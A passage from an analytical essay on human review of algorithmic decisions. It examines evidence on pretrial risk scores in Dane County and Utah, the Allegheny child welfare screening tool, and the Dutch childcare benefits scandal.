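The only unknown term in the error rate is the share of defendants who would not be rearrested if released. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, this share should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. To use invented numbers, suppose judges without the score release 75 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 are rearrested before trial and 60 are not. Judges with the score release 74, of whom 13 are rearrested and 61 are not. The score has then prevented two mistaken releases and one mistaken bail order per 100 defendants, whatever the unknown share is. Researchers can use this method to estimate whether the score makes judges wrong more or less often, but not how often judges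 are wrong.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the PSA score did not significantly change their error rate, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants. They also found no clear sign that judges knew which recommendations to override. But the score alone would have done worse than the judge, because it would have required cash bail from many more people who would have had no new arrest. For non-white defendants, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's. Anyone who considers a needless bail order at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest should prefer the judge alone to the score alone. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better, and the score alone did not do better at any ratio the researchers tried. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was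 harsher than the judge. That result is little evidence about the much stronger models available now.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method because the data were interim, but the findings in the trial's final report are consistent with theirs. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that judges' decisions shifted modestly towards the advice. Among defendants who scored 5 for new criminal activity, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge had the score and 58 percent when the judge didn't. Judges mostly made up the difference with bail of $500 or less. Yet 28 percent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group had a new arrest or other recorded new criminal activity before their cases ended, a difference that could easily be chance.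 Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The tool did better in Fulton County, where higher scores went with significantly more missed court dates and arrests, according to Advancing Pretrial, which promotes it. The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect on defendants' behavior. The researchers estimate that only about five percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even perfect advice on bail could have done little to reduce crime, and the trial's null result gives little reason to criticize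 the judges.

A result from one courthouse also depends on the habits of the people working there. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reused the Dane County records to simulate additional judges with various biases and see how much the trial's estimated effect on decisions would change.

In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that county staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final report came four years after that change.

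### The same score without a hearing

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The judge made the first bail decision on a computer, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The judge had a file with the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always by the arresting officer, and could search online for a criminal history. For a randomly chosen half of defendants, the judge also had the PSA.

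Utah's judges departed from the PSA in the opposite direction from Dane County's, more often by being stricter than it recommended. Without the score, they set cash bail despite a PSA recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of cases, compared with 46.1 percent when they had the score. They released someone against a stricter recommendation in only about 5 percent of cases. The PSA therefore appears to have made Utah's judges more lenient, while in Dane County it made judges harsher towards people with high scores.

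The comparison can't establish that judges are harsher when they hear only from the police, because the two places have different laws, bail practices and frameworks for turning scores into advice. But the difference is large, so nobody should take "judges are more lenient than the algorithm" as a general finding.

Imai and colleagues have a more basic objection to risk scores, which is that they do not predict the effect of bail. The PSA predicts what a defendant will do without bail, but bail is useful only if it would change what the defendant does. Whatever the judge decides, some people will be arrested again and others will not. A high score does not show whether bail would deter a person, have no effect, or make a new arrest more likely, perhaps because he loses his job after a week in jail. A judge can therefore follow an accurate prediction and still make a pointless decision. Imai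 and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would compare the likely outcomes of each possible decision and let officials state how much they regret a needless bail order. They have not built such a score, but they use the idea to evaluate the Utah decisions. They find that the gap between judges with and without the PSA widens as one gives more weight to the burden of bail and to regret.

### Following wrong advice

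Public debate about human oversight focuses on officials who believe the computer when it is wrong. The clearest recent evidence that people do this comes from outside the courts. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated by gender for some participants and had been made fair for others. Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and their answers suggested that they needed guidance on when to override the system.

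People also follow bad advice from other people, so following a bad prediction from an algorithm is not necessarily automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared the two in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after receiving a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. None of the experiments found that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

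That result does not rule out the possibility that participants gave both advisers too much weight. A comparison between the two would then show no difference, and the claimant whose payslip the caseworker ignored would be no better off. By contrast, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, found that people placed high trust in algorithmic risk assessments even after learning that these did no better than laypeople.

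The participants in the Joint Research Centre's study did this kind of work for a living, which makes its findings more relevant to a government office than most. But their choices did not affect real applicants, and no colleague or appeal tribunal could correct them. Dane County's judges, whose decisions were real, rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. Judges also have unusual authority and independence. A junior benefits clerk who must explain every override to a manager might behave much more like the bankers, though none of these studies tested that.

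### Overriding right advice

A reviewer can also make a system's predictions less accurate. In *Disparate Interactions*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would offend or miss court if released, and showed some of them a risk assessment. Workers who saw the assessment predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the assessment alone. The workers also couldn't judge how accurate the assessment or their own predictions were, which makes it hard to know when to depart from the assessment.

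In Dane County, the judge did better than the score. This result probably differs from Green and Chen's because the two experiments tested different jobs. The online workers had a short written profile and no professional experience, while the judge had a hearing and a career's worth of similar cases. The quality of the score also matters, because one that sorts people badly is easier to improve on. Green and Chen's finding therefore applies best to offices where the reviewer has roughly the same information as the computer. This is true of plenty of back-office work, but in a good hearing the judge learns things the computer doesn't have.

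Conditions in Utah were closer to those in the laboratory because the judge had little information about the defendant. When judges set bail without seeing the PSA, 14 percent of the defendants for whom it recommended release had a new arrest within two years. The figure was 23 percent where the PSA recommended against release. This suggests that the score had identified a safer group and that many of the bail orders in that group were unnecessary. It is not proof, because the bail order may itself have affected who was arrested, and Imai and colleagues warn against reading the raw figures as a test of accuracy.

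Practitioners often say that overriding risk scores lowers accuracy. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* repeats this claim from another study, and explains that judges distrust short tools that omit factors they consider important. It also describes a different tool, in King County, whose developers worked with the local courts and included drug treatment, employment and living situation. If judges override a score because it omits a defendant's job, adding employment to the tool may reduce overrides more than telling them to trust the score.

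### Overriding unevenly

Reviewers who override at a sensible rate overall might still be unfair, if they give some groups the benefit of the doubt and not others. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to depart from the default of release, and demand money, when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar moderate-risk defendant was white. Part of the wider racial gap arose instead because judges in whiter counties had responded more strongly to the new law. Albright could compare defendants only on what was in the records, so some of the difference in overrides might reflect facts that judges knew but the records lacked. Her result is compatible with Stevenson's, because Albright studied the initial bail decision and Stevenson's finding on race concerned who stayed in jail.

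Green and Chen saw a similar pattern among their online workers. Those who saw the risk assessment raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. These workers were anonymous laypeople making no real decisions, but Green and Chen could control the cases, which Albright could not do in her study of real judges' decisions. The agreement between the two studies is therefore some reason to take the problem seriously.

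Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed that officials follow an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype they already hold and find reasons to doubt it when it does not, which they call selective adherence. In their second study, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third study repeated the design with civil servants and did not find the effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, and the effect may instead be weaker among civil servants or unreliable in general. One positive result and one failed replication do not establish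 that government officials adhere selectively.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives it some indirect support. Participants given the fair system made less biased choices than those given the discriminatory one, but their own gender biases still affected the outcome. In Dane County, by contrast, the PSA made no significant difference to racial fairness.

Uneven overrides can do damage even when they are rare. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the official who chooses an algorithm to serve a policy goal, such as reducing unemployment among women, from the caseworkers who approve its recommendations. They show mathematically that the official can choose the wrong algorithm if she ignores what the caseworkers will do, even when they are allowed to change only a small fraction of recommendations.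 In a simulation on a standard dataset, a limited number of overrides had a significant effect on the results. Each caseworker may also serve a different part of the population and see nothing wrong in her own files. The simulation shows that a few overrides can have this effect, but not how often they do. It also takes the policy goal as given, although a caseworker who frustrates a bad goal may be doing her job well.

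### What the defendant could have added

Almost none of this research included the affected person's own account. Participants in the laboratory and survey experiments read profiles and predictions. Kentucky's judges typically made their first bail decision by telephone with a pretrial officer. In Utah, the only account of the arrest normally came from the arresting officer. Dane County held hearings where a lawyer could speak for the defendant, but the researchers' analysis used the defendant's age, race, gender, record and scores, and nothing said at the hearings.

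The PSA can also be calculated without input from anyone involved in the case. Dane County's clerks worked it out from online records, which makes it a mild example of what the earlier discussion of testimony called obviation. Suppose a defendant missed a court date because he was in hospital. The score counts the missed date, and he can explain it only to the judge. The Dane County design did give defendants one real advantage, since their lawyers had the printout and could dispute the events listed on it.

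The omission also limits what the evidence can show about reviewers. Experiments that give a person and an algorithm much the same facts test the person where she has the least to add, because she can't learn anything the algorithm doesn't know. They support Green's doubts about human oversight where reviewers work from a file, but they provide much less evidence about reviewers who can question the person affected by the decision.

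A hearing may not solve the problem either. A judge who has already seen a 5 out of 6 may find the hospital story less believable than she otherwise would, and we can't tell from these studies whether that happens. Testing this would require a trial that randomised both the score and the defendant's statement, then checked whether the statement changed fewer decisions when the judge could see the score.

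## Child welfare call screening in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help call screeners decide which families to investigate. Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, the screeners have information that the algorithm doesn't, because they talk to the person who is worried about a child. The county has given outside researchers unusual access to its records and offices, and their work includes some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence that families had any influence over the tool is much weaker.

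### From the phone call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, and the AFST applies only to these. Workers "screen in" a report when they decide to investigate the family and "screen out" a report when they decide not to.

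*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes how the county screens calls. A screener records the allegation, checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds any other relevant people in the household. She matches their names to the county's Data Warehouse and runs the tool, which gives the report a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor makes the final decision. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners using the tool's first version recorded their own recommendation before they ran it. Green suggested that agencies test a similar arrangement.

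A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014 and about 800 items of administrative data. The first version predicted whether someone would report each child again within two years if the county screened out the report, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened it in. Workers saw the highest score any child in the report received on either prediction. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

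According to the 2024 paper, the score now estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal and harm are different outcomes, because some children suffer harm and stay at home, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe. Removal is also an official decision, usually made after the agency has investigated.

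High and low scores can trigger a default decision. Under the rules in the 2024 paper, a score of 18 to 20 puts a report under the "high-risk protocol" if at least one child in the household is under 16. The screener sees that label instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in". A score of 1 to 12 triggers the "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven, and the software sets the decision to "screen out". Supervisors can change either default, and the county says they regularly do.

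The county used to call the top category "mandatory screen-in", and an older version of its web page said that workers "must" investigate these reports. In practice, supervisors could still screen them out if they documented their reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that, in roughly the tool's first two years, supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children with this label.

The county also says that nobody who investigates a family or handles its case sees the score. The tool should therefore affect which families get a visit but not directly influence what the investigator concludes.

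### When the tool displayed the wrong scores

For about its first year and a half, the tool sometimes showed workers the wrong score. A fault in the database queries returned zeros for some facts about a family's history, and other details changed as a case developed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced, using data on 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017. Researchers could not ethically have shown screeners wrong scores on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to study how reviewers respond to bad advice in real cases.

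Workers relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which reports to investigate. Among reports displaying a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30 percent of the others. If they had relied on the score alone, those two rates would have been equal. They also investigated reports that belonged in the mandatory category at about the same rate even when the displayed score was far too low.

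Workers were worse at noticing when the tool overstated risk. They screened in 66 percent of all reports it flagged as mandatory and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no equally clear sign that workers recognised inflated scores. Review in this period therefore did more for children whose danger the tool had missed than for families it had wrongly marked as dangerous.

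After the county introduced the tool, workers' decisions followed the model's assessment of risk more closely, so the workers had not simply ignored it. Among reports that belonged in the mandatory category, the share that workers investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent, while the overall investigation rate stayed near 45 percent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the workers' success. Screeners could still open the original records, where the family's history appeared correctly, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The second advantage may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had done the job without a tool. It warns that agencies with high staff turnover could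 lose the senior staff's knowledge. An office's reviewers could therefore become much worse at their job over ten years even if the review procedure stayed the same.

The "right" score in this research is only the one the model would have given if its data had arrived intact. Workers showed they could find a risk that the working model would also have found. That is a useful safeguard against broken software, but it doesn't show that they can tell when a working model is wrong. Investigators' decisions provide one piece of evidence from outside the model. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had recognised families whom investigators also thought needed help.

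### Workers and the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' screening decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of relying on the tool alone. Under that policy, the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, the range labeled "high risk". It would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

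County staff then objected to the data. The researchers had used an identifier that contained errors, and they lacked the variable the county used to exclude families with an open case. The county supplied new files, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated every calculation.

| Share of children screened in | First analysis: Black / white (gap in points) | Repeat with the county's data: Black / white (gap in points) |
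|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% (11.3) | 50.5% / 42.7% (7.8) |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 71.0% / 51.0% (20.0) | 67.9% / 50.0% (17.9) |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% (9.0) | 50.2% / 43.1% (7.1) |

The main result held in the second analysis, but a finding about accuracy reversed. The tool alone was right more often than the workers in the first analysis (51.0 percent versus 46.5 percent) and less often in the second (48.4 percent versus 50.4 percent). "Right" here means that the decision fitted what happened later, such as a foster placement or a new report, and the decision to investigate can itself affect both. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these data could not show whether the tool or the workers were more accurate.

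WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports a more basic objection from county officials, who called the research "hypothetical" and said workers can always override the tool. The county has indeed never let the AFST decide alone, so the 20-point gap never affected anyone. But comparing the workers' decisions with the tool's alone is the obvious way to find out what the workers add, and Cheng and colleagues note that critics fear a county might one day automate the decision to save money.

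Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. In the repeat analysis, which used the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of about 59 percent of the Black and white children, while workers investigated about 47 percent. Some of the difference between the two gaps may therefore come from comparing a stricter policy with a more lenient one. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because in the original data workers had the smaller gap at every cut-off Cheng and colleagues tried from 10 to 20.

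A smaller racial gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily better. Cheng and colleagues accept that if Black children in the county were more often in danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. An unnecessary investigation also does harm and can be the first step towards a child's removal from the family.

### The county's own evaluations

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool's impact, and they reported mixed results in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the tool increased accuracy for children whom workers screened in and may have slightly reduced it for those they screened out. The racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

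Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation, which compared the period before the tool with the period from October 2019 to March 2021. The racial gap shrank by 32 percent for investigations, by 92 percent for opening a case, and by 100 percent for removals within six months. Only the 92 percent figure is marked as statistically significant. The later period also included other changes in county policy and the start of the pandemic, and the evaluators could only partly adjust for these.

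The department's 2024 paper repeats all three percentages without saying which were significant, under a heading that says the AFST "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It relies more heavily on a study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, whose comparison group was reports that the tool did not affect. They estimated that the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county's 2023 summary calls this study independent, although Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan belonged to the team that built the tool. Their involvement is a reason to want confirmation from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, provides some confirmation, since access to the algorithm reduced the racial gap in investigations among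 children with low scores.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. The county's evaluators compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. Workers and tool together may well do better than either alone. The size of the benefit over unaided workers is less certain. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, the gap barely narrowed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points after it, though this comparison is raw and covers only the first version.

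### What the workers knew

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research by members of the same team, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model, by contrast, weights an old record according to past data, even if the parent has since changed.

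The 2024 paper cites observations and interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, who found that screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was causing a family's trouble, then decided how far to rely on the score. Screeners also had to consider whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted events over two years. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the model's targets to judging players "at a game they are not actually playing".

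The workers in Kawakami and colleagues' study also complained that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score, and felt that managers discounted their feedback about the tool. The screeners are county staff who use the tool every day, so if they had trouble getting criticism of the model to the people who could change it, a parent was unlikely to find it easier.

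In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams could see a similar score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to history and left out context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. Knowing the context can therefore help workers improve on a score, but it can also give them an easy reason to dismiss one that is right.

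In both counties, the context came mostly from the person who made the report and from official files. A social worker normally visits the family only after the county has screened the report in, so the parent usually has no say in the decision that the tool informs. The screener may doubt a score because a teacher describes a clean, well-fed child, but is much less likely to hear the mother explain that she missed the appointments noted in her file because she had lost her car.

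### Who spoke for the families

The county held community meetings before and during the tool's introduction. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines how official documents describe them. A county question-and-answer document lists six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". An evaluation of the process lists the stakeholders as department staff, caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents the paper studied names an affected family as a participant. Pandey and Saxena call this a "proxy substitution", in which professionals stand in for the community.

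A parent may have attended without appearing in the record, and the advocacy groups may have spoken for parents. If so, we would expect some trace of what they said, but the record of the discussion is sparse. It includes the question of whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and the presenters' answer that it used only data the county already collected and owned.

That answer was relevant to privacy but did not address the new use of the data. A mother who entered a public drug treatment programme gave the county information to get treatment, and the tool could now count it towards investigating her. The county had commissioned an ethical review, which found serious ethical problems in not using the most accurate tool available. The county's reply, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), listed consent and privacy as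 "not considered to be areas of concern". The review's argument from accuracy is strong if everyone agrees on what the tool should predict, but families might have disputed that.

There is evidence that they would have. Anna Brown and colleagues held workshops with people affected by child welfare systems and published the results in 2019. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that general distrust of the child welfare system shaped participants' views of algorithms, as did whether and how agencies told families and caseworkers about risk. Pandey and Saxena draw on the same research for the objection that such tools treat poverty as a defect in the parent. They found no official Allegheny document that considered this objection, even to reject it. However, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and workers saw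 considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms.

Parents' objections eventually appeared in an official document, the department's 2024 paper. It summarises seven discussion groups that Logan Stapleton and other researchers held with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants said that these tools extended surveillance and perpetuated racism, that the money would do more good if it went to families, and that affected families should have more say in how agencies use the tools. The county described the responses as concerns "that did not appear justified". It pointed out that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence on racial gaps, and that some comments were about child welfare in general.

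The evidence on racial gaps is a fair response to the claim that the AFST widened them, but it doesn't address people who want the money spent on families or want a say in the decision. The plans described in the paper include training for screeners, feedback on their overrides, a better display and more evaluation, but no role for parents in any of these.

### The audit and the lawsuit

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that does statistical work on human rights, pursued some of these objections by auditing the tool. According to HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability of Artificial Intelligence*, the audit found that the tool unfairly and inappropriately put certain families in the "high risk" category. HRDAG credits public involvement with helping the auditors correct for bias.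 Its short account doesn't give the number of families affected, so the finding can't be compared with the county's figures.

An individual family has little chance of making the same argument, because the county does not let families or their lawyers see the scores. Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a similar tool when WHYY's report appeared. Officials there planned to share scores if they adopted it, and one manager said it would be "unethical" not to.

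A federal lawsuit raises the same question of what families can know. A couple with disabilities allege that Allegheny County took their child because of those disabilities. According to their lawyers, a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If so, that would be hard to reconcile with the county's assurance that caseworkers never see the score. Citing the television station WPXI, NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that strongly opposes the tool, reported in April 2026 that a judge had refused to dismiss the case. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true. The defendants are all people, so a court might decide the case without ruling on the algorithm.

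WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was also examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. NCCPR doubts the inquiry is continuing but says it has no information either way.

### Poverty or danger

The first version of the AFST used a family's receipt of public assistance to predict risk. The second, introduced in November 2018, dropped this and added birth records, which shows that the county can reconsider an input. The change removed the most obvious sign of poverty but not the others. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, quoted in WITF (2021), points out that the county has extensive records on people who use public services and none on parents who pay privately for drug treatment, counselling or financial help. The model can therefore have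 very different data on two mothers with the same addiction. Because it predicts removals, its scores may also reflect any past tendency of caseworkers and judges to treat poor families more harshly.

The county could reasonably reply that these records still help to identify children in danger, and that its screeners consulted the same records before the tool existed. If records of poverty help to predict serious harm, removing them might cause the county to miss a child who needs help. The people who live with those records could help to answer whether any predictive value comes from poor children being in more danger or from officials watching poor families more closely. A screener who thinks a mother's old treatment record is irrelevant can recommend screening out her report, but the tool will still count such records when it scores the next family. The meetings could have taken up that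 problem, but in the surviving record of them, presenters explain that the county already owned the data.

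## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has subsidised childcare for working and studying parents since 2005. The state pays in advance and later calculates how much each family was entitled to. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority, runs the scheme, which served about 583,000 households in 2020. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Many had to repay money they had already spent on a nursery or childminder.

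Michigan's MIDAS could issue accusations without any official's involvement. Toeslagen also had a risk model, but officials reviewed the claims it selected and had the power to approve them.

### How a claim came under suspicion

Toeslagen began using its "risk classification model" in 2013. The fullest account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims, and the more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each month the computer scored new claims and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1, and officials received the 100 with the highest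 scores. Toeslagen described the rule slightly differently, as everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. Claims with low scores went through automatically.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Toeslagen's director said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk, though never enough by itself to produce a high score. The surviving scorecards show the indicator from March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority has said it dates back to 2013. Toeslagen removed the indicator after a round of model training showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

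Citizenship has some connection with entitlement, because foreign nationals must be living in the country lawfully to receive the benefit. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data and that the citizenship indicator was discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, wrote that the ministry had endorsed these conclusions when it sent the authority's report to parliament in 2020. Yet in August 2021 the government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because the model scored people differently depending on whether they had Dutch nationality.

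A press article reposted by the AI Incident Database lists dual nationality and low income as major risk indicators. The scorecards contradict the claim about dual nationality, because the model counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality only as Dutch. Officials did look up second nationalities, but in separate fraud investigations.

An official reviewing a flagged claim could see what the parent had entered and the parent's nationality, but not which indicators had produced the score. An official reviewing a foreign mother's claim, for example, could not tell whether the distance to her nursery or her citizenship had raised the score, and so could not discount the citizenship points or tell her what to explain.

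### One claim, from flag to repayment

A hypothetical example shows where a parent's account could have entered the process. The figures are invented, but the procedure is the one described in the two reports above and in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of an inquiry committee of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. A mother earns little, so the state covers 96 percent of her childcare costs, the highest rate. Her nursery charges €12,000 a year. She receives €11,520 and owes the remaining €480, but manages to pay only €300.

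When she reports a change in her childcare, the model gives her claim a high score and Toeslagen withholds the new payment. Nobody has asked her anything, because the model calculated the score from data already in the system.

An official now opens the claim. Under Toeslagen's procedure, the official may check the data without contacting her, phone her, write to ask for evidence, or invite her to an office. A phone call could settle the matter quickly, because she would explain that she is €180 behind and ask for time to pay. But the official usually sends a letter asking for documents.

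A parent sends her contract and bank statements, but Toeslagen isn't satisfied, so she asks what is missing or wrong. Amnesty International found that parents who asked this were often met with silence, and that the tax authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. Without an answer, she can only send more documents and hope the right one is among them. The model's secrecy doesn't explain this silence, because even if an official didn't know why the computer had selected her, they would know which document was missing.

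Toeslagen then sets her benefit for the year at zero and demands all €11,520. She can object, but the Tweede Kamer committee found that Toeslagen handled objections slowly and not independently of the person who made the first assessment. If she goes to court, the judge may not have the whole file. The committee found that in several cases the government had released information, including files for court cases, late, incompletely or not at all because it wanted a particular legal or political result.

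Finally, she asks to repay what she can afford. Toeslagen normally offered a personal arrangement based on the family's finances, and after two years stopped actively collecting whatever remained. It refused such an arrangement if it thought the debt was due to intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters were also classed as intentional or grossly negligent by default, without any verification, if they received more than €10,000 a year in benefits or had to repay more than €3,000. Our mother exceeds both limits. She must now pay €480 a month for 24 months. Each payment equals her own share of the nursery bill for a whole year. If she falls behind, the tax authority can seize her car or, if she owns her home, force its sale.

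A parent could have explained whether she meant to cheat, but Toeslagen inferred her intent from the size of her debt. According to 2019 notes to the junior finance minister, Toeslagen had refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal arrangement on these grounds, in many cases without a second official's assessment. One common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

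### Small errors and full repayment

Toeslagen demanded the whole €11,520 under what the Dutch call the "all-or-nothing" approach. If a parent had not paid the full personal contribution, or a signature was missing from the contract, it reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. Poorer parents generally had to repay more because they had received more. A high-income family with a subsidy of 33.3 percent would have owed about €4,000 for the same mistake at the same nursery.

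The Tweede Kamer committee found that neither the wording of the law nor the parliamentary debate showed a deliberate choice of this approach. But Parliament had left out a hardship clause that might have softened it. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation and is also the highest court for these cases, had recommended the clause in 2004 to let Toeslagen depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because Toeslagen had to process huge numbers of payments mechanically and exceptions would slow it down.

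In 2009, Toeslagen asked the state's lawyer whether it could reduce the benefit to zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. He advised assessing each case individually and thought a proportionate reduction was possible, but he also said a case could be made for the strict approach. Toeslagen chose the strict approach and defended it in court, and the Council of State did not reject it. Toeslagen then extended it to paperwork errors, and the court did not reject that either.

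Each institution could now rely on another. In 2012, the junior finance minister, Weekers, wanted parents in one case to pay only the missing contribution. That December, the Council of State upheld full repayment, and his officials told him that the law left no other option. Toeslagen had itself chosen to demand full repayment, but the practice had come to look like a legal requirement.

The Council of State abandoned the approach in October 2019, and the government changed the rule from 25 December. Toeslagen now bases the benefit on the childcare costs parents actually paid. Under this rule, the mother in our example would have been entitled to 96 percent of €11,820 and would have had to repay about €173.

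### Suspicion by group

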